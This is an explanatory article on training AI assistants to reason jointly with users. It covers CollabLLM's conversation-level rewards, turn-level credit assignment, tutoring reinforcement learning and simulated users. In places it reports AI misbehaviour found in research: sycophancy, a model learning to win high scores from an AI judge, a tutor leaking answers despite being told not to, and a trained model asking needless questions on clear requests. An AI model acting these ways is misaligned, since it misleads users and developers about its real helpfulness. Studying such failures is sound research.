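# Training AI assistants to explain and reason jointly with their users

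## Why assistants trained to answer seldom reason with their users

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a large language model (a program that generates text) that its developer has trained further to answer questions and carry out requests. This further training mostly rewards good answers one at a time. Since about 2025, a small body of research has instead aimed to build assistants that work through a problem with a person over several exchanges. Some of these researchers have trained models and run experiments, while others have so far only made proposals.

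Jain (2025), in *Collaborative Causal Sensemaking*, illustrates the aim with an invented physics class. A pupil called Ty keeps misapplying Newton's third law, which holds that when one body pushes on another, the other pushes back equally hard. Ty draws the force diagrams correctly but explains them wrongly. An ordinary assistant would prescribe a worksheet. Jain's imagined assistant, Lev, tells the teacher, Dr. Di, that the diagrams are right and asks whether the words might be the problem. (They could well be, since a "reaction" in everyday English comes after the thing it reacts to, but in Newton's law it does not.) Dr. Di and Lev test the idea together, and Dr. Di stops re-teaching diagrams and works on vocabulary instead.

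In joint reasoning, a person and an assistant build, criticise and revise a shared account of a problem and of what they want from it. It has three parts, all present in the physics class. Lev voices uncertainty by offering the linguistic explanation as a guess to check. Lev and Dr. Di build a causal explanation together, since each has a view of what causes Ty's mistakes and either view could be rejected. Dr. Di revises her goal of covering momentum by Friday because she decides that correcting misunderstandings of the third law matters more. Joint reasoning doesn't require agreement. Jain wants the assistant to avoid sycophancy (agreeing with the user against the evidence) and to contest the teacher's view when the evidence contradicts it.

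Nobody has built Lev. Jain proposes a research agenda but reports no experiment, and concedes that a well-prompted language model can already imitate such a conversation. Jain calls for training that makes the behaviour reliable without a special prompt, and for an assistant that still remembers, weeks later, what it and the teacher worked out together. Jain also sketches a formal objective that subtracts penalties for diverging beliefs and goals from the ordinary task score.

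### What a reward for single replies teaches a model

A model's *policy* is its rule for choosing what to do next. For a language model, the policy is the probability of each possible reply, given the conversation so far. A *reward* is a numerical score for what the model did. In *reinforcement learning*, the model tries many replies, each reply receives a reward, and the training program adjusts the policy to make high-scoring replies more probable. *Preference training* aims to produce replies that people prefer. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare replies, developers train a second model to predict those judgements, and that model supplies the reward.

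Many recent projects use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), in which the model writes several replies to the same prompt and a scorer grades each one. Training then makes the replies that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely.

Training on conversations also requires someone for the assistant to talk to, and people are slow and expensive. Researchers often use a *simulated user*, a language model that plays the person's side, and an *AI judge*, a language model that scores replies or whole conversations. *When and What to Ask* (2026), which teaches models to ask for missing information, uses one model for both jobs. It plays a user who reveals only what the assistant explicitly asks for, decides whether the assistant has asked a question or given a final answer, and grades the answers.

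*One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of behaviour, includes an ambiguous question in which a user asks where the City-County Building is, meaning the one in Salt Lake City but not naming the city. Suppose, for illustration, that a grader gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for any other reply, and that the model has a one in three chance of guessing the right city. Guessing then earns a third of a point on average, while asking "Which city do you mean?" earns zero because it contains no answer. Training therefore favours guessing, and would do so even if the chance of being right were one in a hundred.

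Scoring the whole conversation reverses the order. The assistant asks, the user names the city, and the assistant answers correctly with probability *q*, say 0.95. With a penalty *c* of 0.1 for the user's extra trouble, asking is worth *q* − *c* = 0.85. The assistant should ask whenever *q* − *c* is greater than *p*, the chance that an immediate answer is right, so an assistant that is 90 per cent sure should just answer. Scoring a reply by its later consequences is the idea behind CollabLLM, one of the better-known training methods in this field.

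Preference training is less one-sided, since a rater may like a question, but raters compare a finished answer with a question that has not yet helped the user. Benchmarks also discourage asking. *When and What to Ask* points out that they typically pose a fully specified question and judge only the final answer. Developers who watch those scores therefore see no gain from asking. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) illustrates the result with a question that has two plausible answers, depending on which year the user means. A standard model answers immediately and incorrectly combines the two.

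Jain extends the complaint beyond questions to training examples, which record what experts said but leave out how they changed their minds. Training for step-by-step reasoning does not supply what is missing, because the model still learns to satisfy a label or an automatic checker, without a partner whose view of the problem changes. This seems to describe the training correctly, but it does not yet show that a different reward would produce a good partner.

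*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 180 participants worked through everyday decisions with an assistant that either did or did not ask clarifying questions. Some of the assistant's recommendations contained planted errors that broke an explicit constraint. The questions made participants feel better understood and more satisfied, but also made them less careful. Participants spent less time reviewing the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were also more likely to let an error through when it was in the part of the decision that the assistant had asked about.

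A developer who used satisfaction as the reward would therefore have reinforced the questions without detecting the loss of scrutiny. To answer "Which city do you mean?", the user only has to supply a fact and can then go back to waiting, whereas Dr. Di had to judge a hypothesis and could have rejected it.

### Whether people and AI do better together

The case for joint reasoning rests on *complementarity*, in which a person and an AI together decide better than either does alone. Even if a doctor diagnoses better with an AI than without it, the pair falls short of this standard if the AI alone would have done better still, because the doctor's part in the decision made it worse.

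Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) carried out the main meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier experiments, in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* They registered their plan in advance, screened 5,126 papers, and kept only experiments that measured the person alone, the AI alone, and the two together. This left 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, with 370 effect sizes. They measured effects with Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two average scores in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual scores vary.

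On average, the human-AI teams outperformed people working alone by 0.64, but they underperformed whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). For the average task in the sample, using only the stronger of the two would have produced better results on the outcomes the experimenters measured.

Results varied widely around this average. On decision tasks, which involved choosing from a fixed set of options, the teams did worse than the better party by 0.27. On creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, they did better by 0.19, but this gain is based on only 34 effect sizes and could be chance (the interval runs from −0.09 to 0.48). The difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks combine parts that need a person's knowledge or inspiration with routine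 parts that an AI does well, so the work divides naturally.

Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered more. When the person alone was better than the AI, the team beat both, by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the team fell short of it by 0.54. One of the pooled studies shows both patterns with the same design and an equally accurate AI. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 55%, and together they got 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues say this is probably because only people who are good at a task can tell when to overrule the AI.

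The same team has since updated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the data. The October 2026 run pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, nearly all of them new to the analysis. Teams of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of whichever of the person or the AI did better alone by 0.35. The 0.35 is less reliable because it rests on the 54 experiments that also measured the AI alone, and it shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers. The checks on the AI agents were also small, with samples of 30 papers at each stage. Still, the two analyses found effects in the same direction, though they share almost no experiments and the older one mostly covered systems that generate no text.

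Jain attributes the shortfall to how developers train assistants. The meta-analyses are consistent with that explanation, but also with others. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave its input and a person then made the final decision, which is very different from the exchange between Lev and Dr. Di. Displaying the AI's confidence or an explanation did not help in that analysis, though the 2026 update found larger gains over people alone when the AI gave an explanation. Neither result is much evidence either way, because reading an explanation is only a small part of joint reasoning.

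An alternative remedy is for people and AI to reason together less and divide the work more. In the update, teams did better on both comparisons when the person and the AI handled different sub-tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as something to test in new experiments, because the studies that divided the work may also differ from the others in other ways.

### Whether to train for collaboration at all

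Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, makes the fullest case for training models to work with people. Its May 2026 research preview, *Interaction Models*, criticizes AI laboratories for often treating autonomous work as a model's most important ability. It argues that in most real work, people cannot specify everything at the start and leave the model to finish alone. They have to clarify and correct as they go, which is hard with current systems because the model takes in nothing new while the user is typing or while it is writing its reply. The company compares this to settling a crucial disagreement by email.

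The company's remedy is an *interaction model*, which handles sound, video and text in 200-millisecond slices, taking in one and producing another, so it can interrupt or speak while it listens. A second model works on harder problems in the background while the first keeps the conversation going. On FD-bench v1.5, which tests how a model copes with interruptions and background speech, the company's model scored 77.8, compared with 54.3 for the best rival system in its comparison. That is a large lead on timing, but the benchmark does not measure whether anyone understood a problem better or made a better decision.

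*The Future Worth Building Is Human* (Thinking Machines, July 2026) makes the more interesting argument, which is about knowledge. A shopkeeper or a chef knows local things that change all the time and that nobody has written down. The economist Friedrich Hayek held that central planners fail, however clever they are, because such knowledge never reaches them. The company applies Hayek's argument to AI, saying that an AI working alone is in the planner's position and that an AI built for autonomy crowds out the people who have the knowledge. It grants that AI advances quickly without human participation in chess and mathematics, where the goal is fixed and easy to state and nothing relevant is hidden. It also accepts that a machine should do by itself whatever it does reliably.

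The boldest statement of the opposing view comes from medicine. In the JAMA essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (2026), Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues argue that AI alone is likely to give better care than doctors or doctor-AI teams in the cognitive parts of medicine, such as taking a history, making a diagnosis and choosing tests. Once the AI is consistently better, they write, doctors who oversee it will probably introduce more errors than they correct. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, replied in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that medicine is an art and that physicians have to stay in the loop. His reply concerns the nature of medicine and does not answer the argument about errors.

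Both camps have a stake in the debate. Thinking Machines sells tools for customising models, and Vinod Khosla, who co-wrote the essay, invests in AI as a venture capitalist.

Evidence from office work supports the essay. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to one of 13 language models or to none, and had experts grade the results out of 7. On analysis and writing tasks, people without AI averaged 3.52, while people with AI averaged about 4.35, whichever model they had. But the models' own drafts ranged from about 3.5 for the weak models to between 5 and 6 for the strongest, so participants improved the poor drafts but made the good ones worse.

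Pay does not explain this. Participants earned double for a grade of 5, and anyone with a top model could probably have got that grade by submitting the model's draft unchanged. However, the tasks were short, averaging about 26 minutes, and participants used a plain chat window with models not trained to argue against edits that would make a good draft worse.

Developers have seen something similar. Thinking Machines quotes a passage from Anthropic's April 2026 system card (a developer's published report on a model's tests) for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic found the model's benefits less clear when users worked with it interactively, which some found too slow, than when it ran by itself for long stretches. In *Section 7*, an online summary of the card's chapter on users' impressions, early testers describe work they could "set and forget". Thinking Machines takes the passage as evidence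 that developers have neglected to build models for close collaboration, but a sceptic could equally take it as evidence that collaboration gets in the way.

Medicine also provides a counterexample to the essay. Fortune (2025) describes a study in which doctors and ChatGPT together diagnosed better than either alone when ChatGPT gave the first diagnosis and the doctor gave the second opinion. When the doctor went first, the team did worse than ChatGPT alone. So a person can still improve on a stronger AI's work, but whether they help or harm can depend on who goes first.

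Much of the dispute depends on who has the evidence. If everything relevant fits into the prompt and the model judges it better than the person does, the essay's argument is stronger, and a model trained to consult would mostly waste time. Dr. Di's case is different because she has watched Ty in class and Lev has not. The 2024 meta-analysis offers little guidance on cases like hers, because in most of its decision tasks the person and the AI each made the complete decision, and the person then chose between the two.

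## Rewarding a reply for how the whole conversation turns out

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) simulates what would happen after each reply, so that training can reward a clarifying question for what it leads to. It uses a conversation-level reward, scoring whole conversations and training the individual replies on those scores.

### How CollabLLM scores a reply

To decide how much to reward a possible reply, the training program simulates the rest of the conversation. GPT-4o-mini plays the user and responds to the reply, the assistant answers, and the two continue for a fixed number of exchanges. The program does this three times from the same reply, and the conversations differ because both models choose their words partly at random. It scores each conversation and uses the average as the reward for the reply.

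For a reply *m* to a user whose goal is *g*, the reward is

MR(*m*) = E[ *R*(conversation so far + *m* + continuation | *g*) ]

where MR stands for "multiturn-aware reward", E is the average over possible continuations, and *R* is the score of a whole conversation:

*R* = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + engagement

Task success compares what the conversation produced with a reference that the assistant never sees. For a document, the BLEU score measures how many short runs of words the text shares with a real article. Tests check code, and an AI judge checks the final answer to maths problems.

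The middle term penalises length, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The penalty per token, λ, is 0.0005 for code and maths and 0.0001 for documents. The total penalty is capped at 1 so that length cannot outweigh everything else. For code and maths it reaches that cap at 2,000 tokens, after which a longer conversation gets no further penalty.

An AI judge scores engagement between 0 and 1. Wu and colleagues instruct their judge of interactivity to give the top score to an assistant that asks all the relevant questions and clearly addresses the user's needs.

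In an example with invented numbers, a tenant wants a letter to a landlord about a broken boiler. The assistant can draft the letter at once, or it can ask whether the tenant wants a repair, a rent reduction or both. If both replies are scored immediately on task success, the draft gets 0.30 because it partly matches the letter the tenant has in mind, and the question gets 0 because it contains no letter. The program then continues the conversation from each reply three times, for two more exchanges each time.

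| First reply | Run | Task success | Length penalty | Engagement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 1 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Draft | 2 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Draft | 3 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| **Draft** | **average** | **0.45** | **0.20** | **0.40** | **0.65** |
| Question | 1 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.70 | 1.29 |
| Question | 2 | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.70 | 1.33 |
| Question | 3 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
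| **Question** | **average** | **0.60** | **0.12** | **0.60** | **1.08** |

The question scores higher, 1.08 to 0.65, and would still score higher without the engagement score, 0.48 to 0.25. In its third run, the simulated tenant gave a vague answer and the question did worse than two of the three drafts. A single run could therefore have favored the wrong reply, so the program averages several.

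Wu and colleagues describe a similar reversal in a coding task. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply gives code that also converts the text to lower case and deletes common words, which the user didn't request. Another reply asks about the user's preferences. An AI judge of helpfulness rates the code higher. Both replies score zero on an immediate test of task success, because the first reply's code is wrong and the second has no code. When the scoring looks ahead two or three exchanges, the question scores far higher, because the assistant goes on to write code that passes every test.

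The *look-ahead window* is the number of exchanges simulated. Simulating every conversation to its end would take too much computation, so Wu and colleagues tried windows of one, two and three exchanges on the document task, along with rewards based only on the immediate reply. Longer windows generally gave better documents and less text to read. They chose two as a compromise between these gains and the extra computation.

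A short window suits questions whose benefit shows quickly. Dr. Di and Lev would have to teach some vocabulary to find out whether it was Ty's problem, and that would take days. A two-exchange window would end before then, so Lev's suggestion would get no credit even if it was right. The scorer also needs the user's goal in advance. If a simulated Dr. Di dropped her plan to cover momentum by Friday, a scorer that judged the conversation against that plan would count it as a failure.

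The program generates several replies at each point in a conversation and ranks them by score. It then trains the model using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes pairs of a better and a worse reply and makes the better one more likely. In the "online" version, the model being trained writes the replies, so the comparisons reflect its current behaviour.

### What the training changed in simulation

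Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. They compared it with the original model, which they tested both with and without a long prompt telling it to ask clarifying questions and make suggestions. GPT-4o-mini again simulated the user.

| | Untrained | Prompted | Trained (online DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code: pass rate | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Maths: correct answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
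| Documents: BLEU | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Documents: interactivity (AI judge, out of 100) | 46 | 62 | 92 |
| Maths: tokens per conversation | 3,400 | 2,900 | 2,370 |

Wu and colleagues' main claim is that their trained model improved task performance by 18.5% over the best baseline. This figure averages relative gains of 18.2% for code, 32.0% for maths and 5.1% for documents. The absolute gains were 2, 4 and 1.8 points respectively, and the model still failed most of the coding and maths tasks. The maths gain amounts to eight more correct answers on the 200 problems sampled, which could be luck. However, the trained model came out ahead on all three tasks and had shorter conversations, which is evidence of a real effect.

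Interactivity rose most, by a reported 46.3% on average. For maths, that figure uses the untrained model as the baseline, but the prompted model scored slightly higher, and using it instead lowers the average to about 44%. The gain in interactivity is also the least informative result, because the training rewarded an AI judge's rating of much the same quality, and a model can learn to get high scores from a judge.

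Wu and colleagues also tested whether the model had learned when to ask. They took the version trained on coding and asked it both clear and ambiguous questions about short stories. In one story, a child visits the zoo with their grandparents and then goes home, and the user asks where "they" went when they left. The question could be about the family leaving the zoo or the grandparents leaving the child.

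The untrained model asked for clarification on 16% of the ambiguous questions and the trained one on 53%. But the trained model also asked for clarification on 28% of the clear questions, up from 10%. GPT-4o did so on 15% of the ambiguous questions and 4% of the clear ones.

With the two kinds of question weighted equally, the trained model made the right choice 63% of the time, compared with 53% for the untrained model and 56% for GPT-4o. This weighting favors the trained model if most real questions are clear. At these rates, if 100 out of 1,000 questions were ambiguous, the trained model would ask for clarification on about 53 of them, and needlessly on 249 of the clear ones. Training made the model somewhat better at telling the two kinds apart and much more likely to ask in general.

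### The study with 201 people

Wu and colleagues then recruited 201 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement. Each person worked with one of the three assistants for at least eight exchanges, without knowing which one, then rated the document and the interaction from 1 to 10.

Wu and colleagues report in their abstract that CollabLLM raised user satisfaction by 17.6%. Microsoft's *CollabLLM*, on the company's research site, reports much more modest gains over the best baseline: 0.12 points for document quality and 0.14 for the interaction, both on a ten-point scale.

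These figures are compatible because they measure different things. The paper does not explain how it arrived at 17.6%, but the number matches the gap between the 56.9% of CollabLLM's users who rated their document "very good" (9 to 10) and the 39.3% of people using the untrained model who did. If that is the source, 17.6 is a difference in percentage points, and the baseline is the untrained model even if the prompted one did better. It would also reflect only the share of people who gave a 9 or 10. If 18 people in every 100 had given a 9 instead of an 8 and nobody else had changed their rating, that share would have risen by 18 points but the average by only 0.18. CollabLLM's documents averaged 8.50, so a gain of 0.12 is about 1.4%.

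The published percentages are consistent with groups of 58 people for CollabLLM and 61 for the untrained model. At those sizes, the 95% confidence interval around the 17.6-point gap runs from about zero to 35 points. The study therefore suggests that people liked the documents written with CollabLLM more, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

CollabLLM's users finished 10.4% faster than people with the untrained model and 15.6% faster than people with the prompted one. Microsoft reports a saving of 129 seconds over the best baseline. This is evidence against the worry that questions waste time, at least for writing.

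The comments are more directly relevant to joint reasoning. One person complained that the untrained model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". Another praised CollabLLM for "making you think of things you never thought of", though it also asked someone to repeat information they had already given. Users of the prompted model complained that it asked the same questions over and over.

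All of these ratings come from people judging their own documents, so they would not reveal the loss of scrutiny that Zheng and colleagues found.

### The same reward on scientific conversations

In *CollabSciReM*, Gaddipati, Rabby and Auer (2026) generated 8,620 conversations about research methods. They trained Llama and Qwen models on these conversations, once with the CollabLLM reward and once with their own version of it, which adds scores for justification, logical flow and novelty.

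The CollabLLM reward reliably made replies shorter, but its effect on accuracy was mixed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average answer fell from 1,644 tokens to 479, and its accuracy rose from 22.6% to 30.0%. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers became almost 50% shorter, and its accuracy went from 29.5% to 29.0%. On questions that require applying a theorem, both models' accuracy fell by about 3 points.

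Shorter replies also lost some of their reasoning. When an AI judge compared conversations from the two Llama versions, whose replies were equally long, it preferred the version with the added scores 65.3% of the time. The lost reasoning matters for joint reasoning because a person can contest a recommendation more easily when the assistant has explained it. A reward based on task success, brevity and engagement does not directly encourage the assistant to give its reasons.

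Brevity was sometimes useful, though. When Gaddipati and colleagues removed the length and formatting part of their own reward, the Llama model's GPQA answers grew to 1,966 tokens and its accuracy fell from 31.7% to 23.1%, about the same as before training.

They also ran a small blind study in which people with advanced degrees talked to three versions of the Llama model. On a five-point scale, participants rated the version trained with the scientific scores 0.56 points higher for novelty than the one trained only for accuracy and interaction. The difference in logical justification was not statistically significant (p = 0.085).

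### Which reply earned the score

CollabLLM can score an individual reply because it simulates several ways the conversation could continue from that reply, but this takes a lot of compute. A method that needs less compute lets the model hold complete conversations, scores each at the end, and gives every reply in a conversation the same score. A muddled third reply then gets as much credit as the excellent question that rescued the conversation. This is the *credit assignment* problem. As *EIBench* (2026) puts it, a single final reward "cannot tell which turn helped or hurt the interaction".

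Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, train a second language model to divide up the credit. It starts as a copy of the assistant. For every token the assistant wrote, the program compares the probability that this second model assigns to it with the probability from a frozen reference model:

*r* = β log( *p*(second model) / *p*(reference model) )

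where β is a scaling constant. The value is positive if the second model finds the token more likely than the reference model does. The program adds up *r* over the whole conversation and treats the total as a prediction of success. It then adjusts the second model until the totals are high for conversations that ended well and low for those that ended badly.

Nobody has to label individual replies. To get the totals right, the second model must raise the probability of wording that tends to appear in successful conversations, so the sum of *r* over one reply estimates how much that reply contributed. Wang and colleagues sum over whole replies because the values for single tokens were too noisy. At one stage of training, words such as "with" and "please" had high values, and at the next stage the high values were on other words.

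In the better-performing version of the method, each reply then receives a share of the final reward. If *s*ₖ is the sum for reply *k*, its share is

*w*ₖ = exp(*s*ₖ/η) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ/η)

The shares add up to 1, and η controls how unequal they are. A very small η gives everything to the best reply, and a very large one splits the reward evenly. Wang and colleagues set it to 0.4. At that setting, three replies with invented sums of 0.8, 0.4 and 0 would get 67%, 24% and 9% of the reward.

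They tested the method on a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, and another language model played the users. In "maths tutoring", the user reveals a problem bit by bit and the assistant has to solve it. In the medical task, a simulated patient describes symptoms and an AI judge scores the assistant's diagnosis and advice. The table gives results for one training algorithm, RLOO, which is closely related to GRPO.

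| | Untrained | Same score for every reply | AI judge divides the score | Wang and colleagues' shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: correct answers | 25.8% | 29.1% | 28.9% | 32.5% |
| Documents: BLEU | 25.0 | 37.4 | 42.3 | 44.8 |
| Medical score (out of 100) | 25.5 | 65.1 | 66.8 | 69.2 |

The learned shares did best on all three tasks, but most of the improvement in the medical task, and more than half of it in document writing, came simply from training on whole conversations. In maths, even a random split of the reward reached 30.0%. Wang and colleagues report a 34.4% improvement in maths over giving every reply the same score, but their measure also subtracts for length, and the conversations had shrunk by more than half. The gain in correct answers was 3.4 points, and only 0.3 points with PPO, another training algorithm.

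They also checked the shares against human judgement. Three experts picked the best and worst reply in each of 32 conversations, and the method matched 48 of these 64 choices, compared with 16 expected by chance. So the shares track something people recognise as quality. Gemini 3.0 Pro, a large general-purpose model, matched 58 of the 64, but Wang and colleagues consider such models too slow and costly to use as judges throughout training.

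However, when the final reward is zero, every reply's share of it is also zero. An assistant that asks exactly the right question and then botches the calculation gets no reward for the question. If every attempt at a task fails this way, GRPO and similar algorithms learn nothing from the task, because no attempt scores above the average.

In *InfoPO*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that all the attempts in a group often had identical final scores early in training. This happened in between 31% and 42% of groups on two of their benchmarks. On the third, a set of long customer-service tasks, it happened in 76% of groups for one model and 81% for the other.

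Their solution rewards a question if the answer changes what the assistant does next. After the user replies, the program looks up how probable the assistant's next action was. It then replaces the user's reply with "No information found" and computes the probability of the same action again. The reward is the difference in log-probability, averaged over the tokens of the action. If the assistant asks where a traveller is flying from and the traveller says Boston, a search for flights from Boston is likely with the reply and unlikely without it, so the question gets a high reward even if the booking later fails.

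Kong and colleagues also prove that an assistant must collect at least log *M* of this information in total to identify one of *M* equally likely intentions without error. For eight intentions, that is the most three yes-or-no answers can supply.

A reply can change what the assistant does without improving it, so Kong and colleagues combine this reward with the final score. They give the information reward less weight when final scores vary more between attempts at a task, because the model can then learn more from those scores. On a collaborative coding benchmark, their 7-billion-parameter model passed 53.4% of the hidden tests, compared with 45.7% for the best rival training method. When trained without the final score, it passed 28.5%, only slightly more than the 24.2% before training. On the customer-service tasks, the gains were only around one percentage point.

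Such a reward might encourage vague, open-ended questions, which elicit long answers. Kong and colleagues found that, of the tenth of turns with the highest information reward, 58.8% were targeted questions and 12.4% were generic ones. But generic questions became much more common when they stopped adjusting the weight of the information reward.

Other methods score each reply by the user's reaction to it. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) bases this score on the user's next message and uses it alongside the final task reward. *EIBench* trains models to manage a user's emotions. Its simulator updates the simulated user's emotional state after every reply, and the change in that state can serve as the reward. Both methods require little extra work because the reaction is already part of the conversation. But they depend heavily on the user reacting well to good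 replies, and a person may not react well to an unwelcome objection.

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* aims to reduce the needless questions that CollabLLM asked. It scores each question by how much the answer helps, and adds a bonus for the whole conversation that depends on whether the training data labels the request as ambiguous. A frozen model measures how much each answer helps, because the reward would drift if the model being trained measured it. Someone has to label the requests first, which is easy for a benchmark but harder for everyday conversation.

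All this work on questions rewards the assistant for information it gets from the user. But Lev also had to give Dr. Di a reason to change her mind, and none of these rewards measures whether the user understands the problem better afterwards.

### Tutoring, where the pupil has to succeed

Tutoring comes closer because it aims to improve what the pupil can do. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025) rewards a tutor model for its pupil's success after the conversation. The pupil is another language model, Llama-3.1-8B, working on maths problems that it solves at most 60% of the time on its own.

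The tutor and pupil talk for up to 16 turns. The pupil then attempts the problem several times, and the share of correct attempts is the first part of the reward. AI judges also read the dialogue and check that the tutor was helpful and did not give away the answer. If any of them rejects it, the tutor loses a fixed penalty λ (unrelated to the λ in CollabLLM's length penalty):

reward = solve rate − λ × (1 if any judge rejects the dialogue, otherwise 0)

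Suppose the solve rate is 100% when the tutor tells the pupil the answer and 40% when it gives good hints (these numbers are invented). With λ at 0.5, the reward is 0.5 for telling and 0.4 for hinting, so the tutor learns to tell. With λ at 0.75, the reward for telling falls to 0.25, so the tutor learns to hint.

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO. They ran eight dialogues for each problem and gave every tutor reply in a dialogue the same credit. They tested the model on 500 new problems and used a judge from a different model family to detect leaked answers.

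| Tutor | Rise in pupil's solve rate (points) | Dialogues that leaked the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen 7B | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Trained, λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Trained, λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| Trained, λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Trained, λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o, prompted to tutor | 33.1 | 35.2% |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash (Google's tutoring model) | 4.3 | 0.9% |

The tutor trained with no penalty gave away the answer in nine dialogues out of ten, despite an instruction in its prompt not to. A penalty of 0.75 removed most of the leaks and kept about two thirds of the rise in the solve rate. The tutor trained with that penalty helped the pupil more than twice as much as the untrained model did and leaked about a third as often. A penalty of 1.0 produced more leaks (18.4%) than 0.75 did, but the overall trade-off between preventing leaks and helping the pupil is clear. LearnLM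 almost never leaked the answer and hardly helped the pupil.

The training did little harm to the model's general abilities. A version with a stricter penalty lost less than 2 points on each of three standard tests of knowledge and mathematics.

These results show that a developer can choose the balance between helping a pupil and telling it the answer, but not that anyone learned. The simulated pupil attempts the same problem right after the dialogue, with the text still available, so it can copy an answer the tutor revealed or assemble one from very leading hints, such as the "2+3=?" type given by tutors trained with a low penalty. The pupil's underlying model also never changes, so whatever it gains disappears with the dialogue. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that a real test of learning would come later and use different problems, and that they have not tried the tutor on real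 students.

*PEARL* (2026) tries to make both the pupil and the reward more realistic. Its simulated pupil has adjustable settings for how much it already knows, how it tends to think and how readily it learns. The reward scores complete dialogues for correctness, teaching process and emotional support, and accounts for changes in the pupil's state during the dialogue. Teachers also compared its dialogues with those of other tutors without knowing which was which. Teachers can recognise good teaching in a transcript, but it would take a classroom trial to find out whether pupils learn from it.

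## Simulated users and whether what is learned from them carries over to people

Most of the gains described so far were measured in conversations between two language models. They matter only if they *transfer*, meaning the assistant keeps its new behaviour with real people and that behaviour still helps them.

Developers simulate users because reinforcement learning needs so many conversations. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, ran about 100,000 conversations to train one small assistant, which took three days on eight graphics chips. They later paid people $10 each to hold one conversation of five or more exchanges. At that rate, the training conversations would have cost about $1 million per assistant, and they trained 16. Simulation also spares people from talking to half-trained models.

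### Two ways to make a simulated user

The more common way is to prompt an existing model to play a user. CollabLLM's prompt, which Suh and colleagues adapted, tells the model to stay in character, make little effort, be vague at first, mention personal preferences and occasionally make mistakes, such as typing "climate chnge". Before each message, the model writes a private note on how good the assistant's current answer is and what to say next. In the writing task of Wu and colleagues, the simulated user can also see the finished article it is supposed to want.

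Prompting a model to role-play a user requires no human data. But the model's developer trained it to be a helpful assistant, so the messages it writes as a user tend to be clear, well organised and cooperative, whatever the prompt says.

The other way is to *fine-tune* a model, or train it further, on what real users wrote. Suh and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT models. They kept the English conversations and removed those that opened with widely copied prompts, which left about 301,000. They gave the model each conversation but trained it to predict only the user's words and a marker for where the user left. In one conversation, a person asks how to turn a website into a PDF, gets a list of steps and writes "Can you do that for me?" The assistant explains that it can't, and the person leaves.

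A simulated user also needs a goal, so another language model summarised what the person in each conversation was trying to do, and the fine-tuned model received this summary at the start. Fine-tuning reduced the model's uncertainty about a real user's next token from the equivalent of choosing among about seven equally likely options to about four. The fine-tuned model had faults, such as repeating its previous message, so the program checked for repetition and had the model generate a new message when it found any.

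### Why a predictable user teaches narrow habits

In reinforcement learning, the *transition function* gives the probability of each possible next situation, given the current situation and what the model does. In chess, the rules and the opponent determine what comes next. In a conversation, it is the user:

P(*o*ₜ₊₁ | *o*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

Here *o*ₜ is the conversation up to and including the user's latest message, and *a*ₜ is the assistant's reply. The next situation, *o*ₜ₊₁, consists of *o*ₜ, *a*ₜ and the user's next message, and only that message is still unknown. Since the simulated user writes it, switching to a different simulated user changes the environment in which the assistant learns.

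In the example of the tenant who wants a letter about a broken boiler, again with invented numbers, the assistant can ask four questions at once or just the most important one. If it asks four, the letter is good 90% of the time when the tenant answers them all and 40% of the time otherwise. If it asks one, the letter is good 75% of the time. Even with a reward that correctly measures whether the letter is good, an assistant trained with a role-playing user that always answers everything would learn to ask four questions. But if only 40% of real tenants answer all four, asking four produces a good letter just 60% of the time (0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 40%), so asking one would be better.

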